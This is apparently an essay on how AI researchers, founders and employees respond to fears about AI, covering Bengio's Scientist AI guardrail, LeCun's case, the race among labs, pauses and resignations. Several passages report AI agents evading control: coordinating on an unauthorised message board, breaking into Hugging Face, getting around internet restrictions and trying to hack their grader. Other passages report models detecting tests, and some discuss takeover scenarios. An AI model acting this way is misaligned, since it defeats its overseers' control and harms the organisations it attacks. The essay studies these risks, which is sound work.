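Bengio had already heard about the risks from students and read about them in *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines pursuing fixed goals could escape human control. But he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and that AI could help cure diseases in the meantime. ChatGPT led him to shorten his estimate to between five and twenty years.

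So far his account resembles Hinton's, but Bengio also wrote that it is painful to think one may have contributed to something terribly destructive. People faced with this thought, he wrote, tend to brush it aside or look for reassuring arguments. Researchers want to feel good about their work, and much of their self-worth depends on it. He suspected that this had affected his own judgement for years without his noticing. Hinton, by contrast, has mostly explained his delay by the state of the technology. When Bartlett asked how he could have missed the danger, he answered that the networks of 20 or 30 years ago were too primitive for the worry to make sense.

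Bengio's explanation is the more uncomfortable one. It applies to worried researchers as well as to the unworried ones it is easily used against. Someone who has staked their reputation on a warning, and gained a new audience by it, would also find it painful to learn that the danger was imaginary. The explanation gives everyone a reason to check their own thinking, but it doesn't establish whose conclusion is right.

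Bengio then moved his research towards safety and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment backed by some thirty governments, which came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal with about $30 million from donors, and gave up the scientific leadership of Mila, the institute he had founded. LawZero is named after Isaac Asimov's Zeroth Law, which forbids robots to harm humanity and takes precedence over his other three laws. De Garis had objected that machines able to redesign themselves might rewrite any such law. Bengio hopes to avoid this problem by building a machine with no goals of its own.

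### A machine that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues (2025) described this machine in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They call a system an agent to the degree that it pursues goals and has the means to act on the world. They fear a highly intelligent agent with the wrong goals, so they propose to keep the intelligence and remove the goals and the means to act. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts, one that produces theories to explain the data and one that uses the theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer.

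A chatbot learns to write what a person would probably write next, and can pick up people's habits of flattery, deceit and self-preservation as it does. A Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence such as "this investment is safe" as evidence that somebody wrote it, and look for possible explanations, such as that the investment is safe or that the writer might be selling it.

The probabilities come from averaging over theories. If D is the data, the chance that an action causes harm is the sum, over every theory T, of P(T | D) × P(harm | action, T). Suppose that three theories fit the data:

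| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 6% |

The total is about 6.3%. A machine that relied only on the most probable theory would estimate almost no danger, while one that averaged the theories would estimate a serious risk because of theory C. This is why Bengio wants to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the chance of harm from each action an agent proposed, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set.

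Nobody can list every theory that fits the data, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum and might miss theory C altogether. A user could also quite easily turn a question-answerer into an agent by asking which action would be most likely to make a company rich, carrying it out and asking again. The paper acknowledges this danger, and its remedy is partly political, because somebody has to stop people from doing this. The guardrail protects only those who install it, and it has to keep up with agents built by companies that spend far more than LawZero can.

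In January 2026 LawZero announced a board that included the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio said in interviews that month that he had become much more optimistic over the past year because he could now see a technical solution. LawZero was still a research programme and had no finished Scientist AI. Bengio's signature on the October letter suggests he doesn't expect the technical solution to be enough by itself.

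### LeCun's case

LeCun led AI research at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013. He has used stronger words than "nonsense" to dismiss the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and Magyar Nemzet reports his view that AI could save humanity from extinction. He expects machines to surpass people in every respect eventually, but he believes the present generation of language models is the wrong way to get there.

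His best-known argument for this compares the text used to train a large language model with what a young child sees. The model trains on around 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person roughly half a million years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry some 2 million bytes a second, so the child has also taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. The child understands that unsupported objects fall and that a toy behind a cushion still exists. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the world isn't in text and can't be learned from any amount of reading.

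The arithmetic is right, but a byte of vision is less useful than a byte of text. Successive moments of a child's view are nearly identical, and children born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else. McCarthy made much the same point against Weizenbaum in 1976. LeCun answers that the repetition makes it possible to learn from the visual world, and blind children explore the world by touch and movement, which a language model can't. His argument is more convincing about physical skills than about intelligence in general.

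He has also argued that language models are bound to go astray because they write one word at a time. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 words and about 0.004% for 1,000. This assumes that the model can never correct a mistake. Newer models often can, so the argument is much less convincing now. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to carry out a long series of steps, which they could hardly have done if they had been unable to correct mistakes.

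LeCun would replace language models with systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. These systems would predict a simplified description of the outcome rather than every pixel, because nobody can foresee details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To act, the system would predict the results of several courses of action and pick the one that best meets its objective.

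He believes this design would be safe because engineers could build guardrails into it. The system would consider only actions that met certain fixed conditions, such as not hurting people, and users could not override those conditions with prompts, as they can with a chatbot. He thinks the fear of takeover confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals. He often compares working out the details of AI safety to making jet engines safe. Nobody could have written safety rules for jet engines before one had been built, he argues, and engineers made them very reliable through decades of improvement.

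The point about domination is a good answer to people who imagine resentful robots, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on resentment. A system that sought control only because control was useful would be dangerous enough. The comparison with jets assumes that engineers survive their failures and learn from them, but Hinton told *The Guardian* in October, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." LeCun expects the early machines to be no smarter than a rat or a cat, so engineers can make their mistakes on those, in closed test environments. This plan is reasonable if progress is gradual and the environments stay closed, though OpenAI wrongly believed that its test environment was closed in July 2026.

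LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds the kind of systems he describes. He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that language models were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". In March, investors put about $1 billion into the company.

### What they really disagree about

Despite their public quarrels, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all expect machines to surpass people and think current language models are hard to control. In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years, which was to build in obedience to people and empathy for them as guardrails.

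They disagree partly about timing. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, the machines Hinton fears need an invention that nobody has made yet, and Hinton's deadline of a year is far too short. To illustrate what language models can't do, LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. A system built around a language model that picked up unfamiliar physical tasks that quickly would be strong evidence against him. Hinton and Bengio should worry less about the near future if several years of larger models brought little improvement.

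But settling the timing wouldn't end the argument, since LeCun is trying to build the missing invention himself. His machine would have objectives and plan how to reach them, so it would be an agent in Bengio's sense, and a better one than a chatbot. LeCun thinks people can write down the right guardrails and correct them as they go, but Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and that until somebody does, the safe course is not to build powerful agents.

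Experiments could inform this disagreement. If LeCun's machines kept to their guardrails despite people's best efforts to make them break out, and still did so as they became more capable, Bengio would have less reason to insist on a machine without goals. If they satisfied the wording of a guardrail while defeating its purpose, LeCun would have to explain why more capable machines wouldn't do the same. Hinton would be the hardest to reassure, because he worries about machines much cleverer than their makers and would learn little about them from the good behaviour of a machine no cleverer than a cat.

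They also disagree about the burden of proof. LeCun wants evidence of danger before anyone restricts research, and he fears that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. Bengio and Hinton want evidence of safety first. No experiment can settle this disagreement, but it helps to know how much each side thinks it would lose by waiting.

### Whether it was cheap to speak

Hinton had little to lose by 2023. He was past the usual retirement age, Google had paid $44 million for his company ten years earlier, and he had the Turing Award. The warnings didn't hurt his reputation, as he won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he says in the documentary that he has a duty to speak because his reputation has made him a spokesman.

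Hinton had given up more for his principles when he was younger. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then funded most American work on AI. His reluctance was about who funded the research, not the research itself, which he continued in Toronto.

Speaking out at little risk is weaker evidence of sincerity than making a sacrifice, but it can be better evidence of what a person believes, because a comfortable retired professor has less need to please anyone. However, status also protects people who are wrong. LeCun was just as safe from dismissal when he said that there was no danger. Seniority allowed all three to be blunt, but it can't explain their views, since they reached opposite conclusions.

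Bengio gave up more than Hinton. He was 59 in 2023 and could have expected to lead one of the world's largest university groups in his field for another decade or more. Instead, he had to start again on problems where others had years of experience. But he has gained a laboratory and the attention of governments, which few computer scientists get.

LeCun's interests are the most complicated. While he worked at Meta, the company stood to benefit when he said that AI was not dangerous, but it was also spending billions on the language models he called a dead end. He told the *Financial Times* that people at Meta would have liked him to stop calling them that. Now his company will prosper only if he's right about language models, and changing his mind about the safety of goal-driven machines would cost him money, because he sells them.

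## Founding AI companies out of fear of AI

The founders of OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021) and Safe Superintelligence (2024) started their companies partly because they feared what other people would build. They were already worried about AI when they raised money to build it, whereas Hinton became seriously worried only after decades of research. LeCun, by contrast, started his company because he thought other people were building the wrong machines.

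### "If it's going to happen anyway"

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk held a similar view, and Altman emailed him that May. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the message, in which Altman said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and start-up pay for the staff. The original Manhattan Project had also begun from fear of a rival, Germany, and continued after Germany gave up.

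Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. Musk seems to have worried less about an accident there than about who would be in charge. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him writing in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The founders planned some safeguards. In November 2015, according to emails that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. In its public announcement on 11 December, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a promise that lasted until it set up a profit-making arm in 2019. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the announcement as it appeared that day, when the founders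 wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website reads "as possible".

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they wrote that they expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". They conceded that nearly everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". Amodei gives a more personal account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He joined the field in 2014 to speed up medical research, and soon faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the odds of AI going well depended on how people built it.

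Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted with the board members who dismissed Altman in November 2023, then supported his return. He left the following spring and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their launch statement, they named one product, a safe superintelligence, and promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They thought that having nothing else to sell would protect them from commercial pressure. It might, but a company can advance as fast as possible and still keep safety ahead only if its safety research progresses quickly.

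### Why a founder is not a replacement

The three companies relied on roughly the same argument:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any one person does.
2. Whoever leads will largely determine how safe it is.
3. Cautious people should therefore try to lead.

The founders of these companies drew an ambitious conclusion from the replacement argument. They meant to be the better owner themselves, rather than look for one as Wiener had done for his methods.

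The replacement argument fits an employee better than a founder. If a researcher turns down a job at an AI company, another candidate probably takes it, and the number of companies stays the same. But a founder who decides not to start a company leaves no vacancy to fill. OpenAI gave Google a rival without replacing it. Altman may have been right that nobody could stop AI, but OpenAI could still affect when AI arrived and how hurriedly people built it. He didn't raise this question in his email.

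Anyone who thinks they are more careful than the current leader can also use the argument that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. Altman and Musk used it against Google. Amodei and Sutskever each left OpenAI to start a company that was supposed to be safer. Musk had also left OpenAI, after failing to get control of it, and he launched xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity while racing each other to build a superintelligent one. Each new company made it more likely that somebody would build powerful AI, even if all the founders were sincere.

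OpenAI offered a partial remedy in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. The promise follows from the argument that careful people should lead, because someone who only wants that shouldn't mind which careful people they are. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed as hard as any two companies in the industry.

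### Four points of risk

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab leads and 10% if a careful one does. Suppose also that a careless lab is certain to lead without the cautious founders, but that a careful lab has a 40% chance of leading if they join. Their joining then lowers the risk from 20% to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

The founders have gained four percentage points, but they have also added a competitor, which may make everyone hurry. If the added competition raises the risk by more than four points, they have made the world more dangerous by joining, even if they are as careful as they believe.

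In general, joining helps only if the added risk is less than q(r − c), where q is the chance that the careful lab leads, r is the risk if the careless one leads and c is the risk if the careful one does. The result is sensitive to all three numbers:

| Assumption | Risk before counting added competition | Added risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 16% | 4 points |
| The careful lab is only slightly safer (18%) | 19.2% | 0.8 points |
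| The careful lab has a 10% chance of leading | 19% | 1 point |
| The careful lab's example also cuts the careless lab's risk to 17% | 14.2% | 5.8 points |

Nobody has measured the 20% or the 10%. Hinton's estimate is in the same range, but it is a personal judgement about AI in general, whereas the argument depends on the difference between companies. The incidents of 2026 suggest this difference may be small. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

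The assumption that the chance started at zero is also doubtful. DeepMind's founders had worried about AI from the beginning, and one of them, Shane Legg, called it his number one risk for the century in 2011. If DeepMind, which Google owned, was already fairly careful, OpenAI had less to gain by overtaking it.

Anthropic has shown that a company founded out of caution can reach the frontier of AI, so 40% is not absurd. But a lead protects people only if it is long enough to use for safety work. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

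Amodei cares most about the last row of the table, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In this race, a responsible company publishes its safety methods and attracts the best staff, so its rivals copy it. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, though he is not a neutral witness. He also admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "accelerates the field".

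Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to safer practices and one to superintelligence, and that it draws other companies into both. He notes that, by Amodei's account, the race to the top also works from second place. This seems right and weakens the case for pushing ahead. Anthropic may once have accepted this point. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and then released models that they described as advancing the frontier.

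The harm from added competition is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can observe the world without these companies. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's founding statement, Matuschak complained that the statement did not discuss how Anthropic would affect other laboratories, or the huge incentives to speed up that its staff and funders would face. The statement should have covered both in detail, because the argument for founding the company depends on competition doing less than four points of harm.

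### A pause that depended on the competition

Anthropic's answer to the worry about incentives was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

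The rewrite made the replacement argument part of company policy, on the grounds that a company that paused with rivals close behind would only let them pass. The argument has some merit, but if the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will rarely have a significant lead, so its remaining promise to pause applies mainly in circumstances that seldom occur. The old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what other companies did.

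The Hugging Face break-in came five months later. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, found that some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September another agent got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, though neither company had a comfortable lead.

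These pauses count against a strong version of the replacement argument, in which a company that stops alone achieves nothing and loses its competitive position. OpenAI reported a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but it kept competing. Because the pauses were short and came after something had gone wrong, they are weak evidence about whether a company would stop for a year because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

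### "We must pace the frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also cited the Hugging Face agents, which he said had behaved like a devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He didn't explain how he had arrived at this timeframe.

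He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so that a slowdown wouldn't let it overtake the United States.

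Amodei had opposed a pause in 2023, when Bengio signed the letter asking for one. He explained that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair point about experiments, but a pause might also have given governments time to write laws, which they needed as much then as later.

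Altman agreed the same day. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quotes his promise that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he didn't outline a policy of his own, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, which suggests he thought each company could manage its own risks.

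Scientists at the AI companies were also among the more than twenty researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, who signed a paper that month. By the middle of 2028, according to some of its tentative extrapolations, AI would be automating research projects that take people months. Hinton and Bengio sell no models, so the paper is harder to dismiss as advertising than an essay by a chief executive.

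### Twice as fast, minus six weeks

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then gave the most detailed outside view so far of how fast one of these companies was moving. METR's researchers, who had access to internal company data, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI itself. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the result may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

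Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. His worry is reasonable, and it implies that a careful company's discoveries can speed up careless ones.

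On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller experiments continued, but dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security.

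A six-week delay each year offsets little of a doubling in speed. A company that works twice as fast for 46 weeks and stops for the other six still makes as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. Returning the frontier to its earlier pace would take a delay of about six months every year.

Anthropic also began keeping each new frontier model out of capabilities research for its first 14 days, and Amodei wanted Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Older models remain in use during the wait, so the rule delays only the extra help the new model would give.

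Within hours, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would relax these as safety methods improve. They want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

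Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would leave the proposed limits to agreement among the companies and didn't name anyone to enforce them, whereas Amodei wants a law.

OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future. This departs sharply from Altman's 2015 email. If somebody will build it anyway, refusing only leaves the job to others, so the promise makes sense only if refusing can accomplish something. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he too writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Joy made a similar promise about his software in 2000,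 and neither man said what evidence would change his mind.

Other companies had not slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

### Warning and advertising

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that he was advertising. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date for the training run or would see it start. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his first essay and two more models ten days before the share sale, so the products that would earn money that quarter arrived on time. The delay affected the training run and the general release of some newer models, which Anthropic was holding back until it could detect misuse better.

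The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement according to Tech Trenches, and 16% according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The increase is weak evidence of a successful advertisement, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

The companies are also accused of wanting rules that only they can afford to follow. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic in 2025. UA.News also gives the economist Alex Tabarrok's answer, that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, and lose influence once the public cares about an issue. But many details of a law are still settled in private. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. A month later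 Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

Other critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this case in 2023, citing exploited workers, the use of people's data without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it in 2025, in survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Reading headlines about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments did not test whether talk of extinction displaces bills on present harms in legislatures, where time is more limited.

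Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. His best example is the model Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. OpenAI likewise points to what it gave up by pausing in September.

Private records help somewhat in judging these claims. Altman had no customers to impress when he emailed Musk in 2015, so he probably believed what he wrote. Anthropic also listed its delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed in October. Even Tech Trenches accepts that the company really moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus would be legally risky. But founders can be wrong about the four points even if they are sincere, and their warnings can help sell shares even when true.

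Sacrifices that outsiders can verify would be better evidence. The evaluators could confirm whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days, if it lets them publish what they find. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy, so the company will have to either act on that policy or explain why she is wrong. Anthropic has also said that it will postpone the training run again if its security isn't good enough by January. A second delay, with Google still releasing models, would be a considerably greater sacrifice than the first.

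## Employees who resign, sign letters or stay

Most people who build frontier models are employees. An employee who becomes frightened can't change the company's strategy alone, and often owns shares that gain value if the strategy succeeds. Since 2024 some of these employees have resigned and publicly explained why. Others have signed letters while keeping their jobs, and many have stayed although they say AI may kill everyone.

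### What silence was worth at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance, meaning how the company and governments should control advanced AI. He quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly once its systems approached human abilities. Two months later he told *The New York Times* he saw a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

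OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests (becomes the employee's own) in instalments over several years. Employees who leave a technology company early normally give up whatever hasn't vested. But OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. The promise also barred them from disclosing that it existed, so those who signed couldn't explain their silence.

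Suppose that an employee has $2 million in vested equity and $1 million still to vest. Leaving would then cost:

| | Leaves and keeps quiet | Leaves and criticises OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Terms before May 2024 | $1 million | up to $3 million |
| Terms afterwards | $1 million | $1 million |

The promise did not discourage people from leaving. Those who left received $2 million that they had already earned, in exchange for keeping quiet afterwards.

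Kokotajlo refused to sign. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. He gave details to a journalist at *Vox*. Within days of her report, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity, dropped the promise from its standard departure papers and released most former employees who had already signed. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, though *Vox* then found his signature on company documents that allowed it.

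Kokotajlo ultimately kept his equity, so resigning cost him much less than he had expected. But he made his decision before he knew that, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. He later founded a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone.

### Leaving the company but not the work

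Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment and, with Sutskever, headed its "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control machines much cleverer than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but *Fortune* later reported that the team never got it. Leike resigned in May 2024 and said in a statement that safety had lost out to new products in recent years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

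According to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring 'safety culture'*, Leike called leaving "one of the hardest things I have ever done" because the problem was so urgent. Later that month he joined Anthropic to work on the same problem. Unlike Rotblat, he went to another team that was trying to build what he feared.

When safety researchers leave, the company loses some of the people most likely to object. OpenAI broke up the superalignment team after Leike and Sutskever left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Max More had predicted that relinquishment would take the careful people out of a field and leave it to the others, and something similar may happen within a single company. Leike took his knowledge to Anthropic, which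 left OpenAI, the company he trusted less, without him.

Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left, and called the race to build human-level AI a very risky gamble. He argued that if one company tried to act responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up, pushing everyone to hurry. Fortune (2025) reported his warning alongside one from Stuart Russell, who called the contest a "race towards the edge of a cliff". If Adler was right, a worried researcher gains little by moving to a more careful company, because that company is in the race too.

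### Two months short of vesting

Jacob Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety. The Hugging Face break-in that July added to his worries. He raised them with his managers and considered a safety job, but concluded that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". On 8 September, aged 27, he announced his resignation on X and said both companies were "gambling with our lives".

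Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes each new model more capable, so his job was closer to the danger than Leike's or Kokotajlo's. He fears recursive self-improvement, which he told AFP could compress decades of research into months and produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. He thinks Anthropic should refuse to do it.

Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests, and he left after four, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). He hasn't said how much he gave up, but an invented example shows how such a rule works. If a $4 million grant vests evenly over four years, except that nothing vests until six months have passed, someone who leaves after four months gets nothing, and someone who leaves after six gets $500,000. Staying those two extra months is worth $250,000 a month, three times the usual rate of about $83,000. With a waiting period like this, the financial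 incentive to stay is strongest just before the period ends.

Coxon told people who suspected a marketing stunt that he had left with nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". It was a good reply, since most earlier critics had resigned after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, which was valued at $1.25 trillion by November. Speaking at Stanford that month, he called the equity "blood money", then explained why he was keeping it: "I like money, bro." The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) describes the ridicule that followed, and his promise a few days later to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, which he didn't name.

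The remark was embarrassing, but the shares are a poor reason to doubt his warning. He wants governments to slow OpenAI down, which would probably reduce the shares' value.

A better objection is that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, yet told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and he thought Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive. Both statements can be true only if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. It may be, but that is a judgement about strategy, which outsiders can make almost as well as he can. His inside knowledge counts for more when he reports that models now routinely notice when researchers are testing them.

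By November he was planning to work for a non-profit. He would have liked to do safety research but thought there was no longer enough time for it. "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem," he said.

### Resignations over other fears

Mrinank Sharma headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which worked to prevent misuse of the company's models. When he resigned in February 2026, he posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Tech Brew (2026), he meant several crises, not only AI. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

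Of all these people, Sharma broke most completely with his work, but his letter was of little use to others because they couldn't tell from it whether Anthropic had ignored a particular danger or he was simply exhausted. The same week, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig gave a specific reason for leaving in *The New York Times*. OpenAI was putting advertisements into ChatGPT, and she thought it would come under growing pressure to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Her fear was unrelated to extinction, and anyone can check over the next few years whether it comes true.

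Vie McCoy, a researcher who announced in early December 2026 that he had left OpenAI, feared a future in which people might live well but under the permanent rule of machines. The Intellectualist (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines*, quotes his summary, "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)". This future is much like Moravec's nature preserve, which didn't trouble Moravec. McCoy gave up his job over it and planned to work full-time on a project called Coevolution.

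McCoy's fear is harder to act on than Coxon's. A company can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but no test will show when people have handed over too much. Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapists had the same difficulty.

### Why others stay

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, though he did not resign himself. In a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

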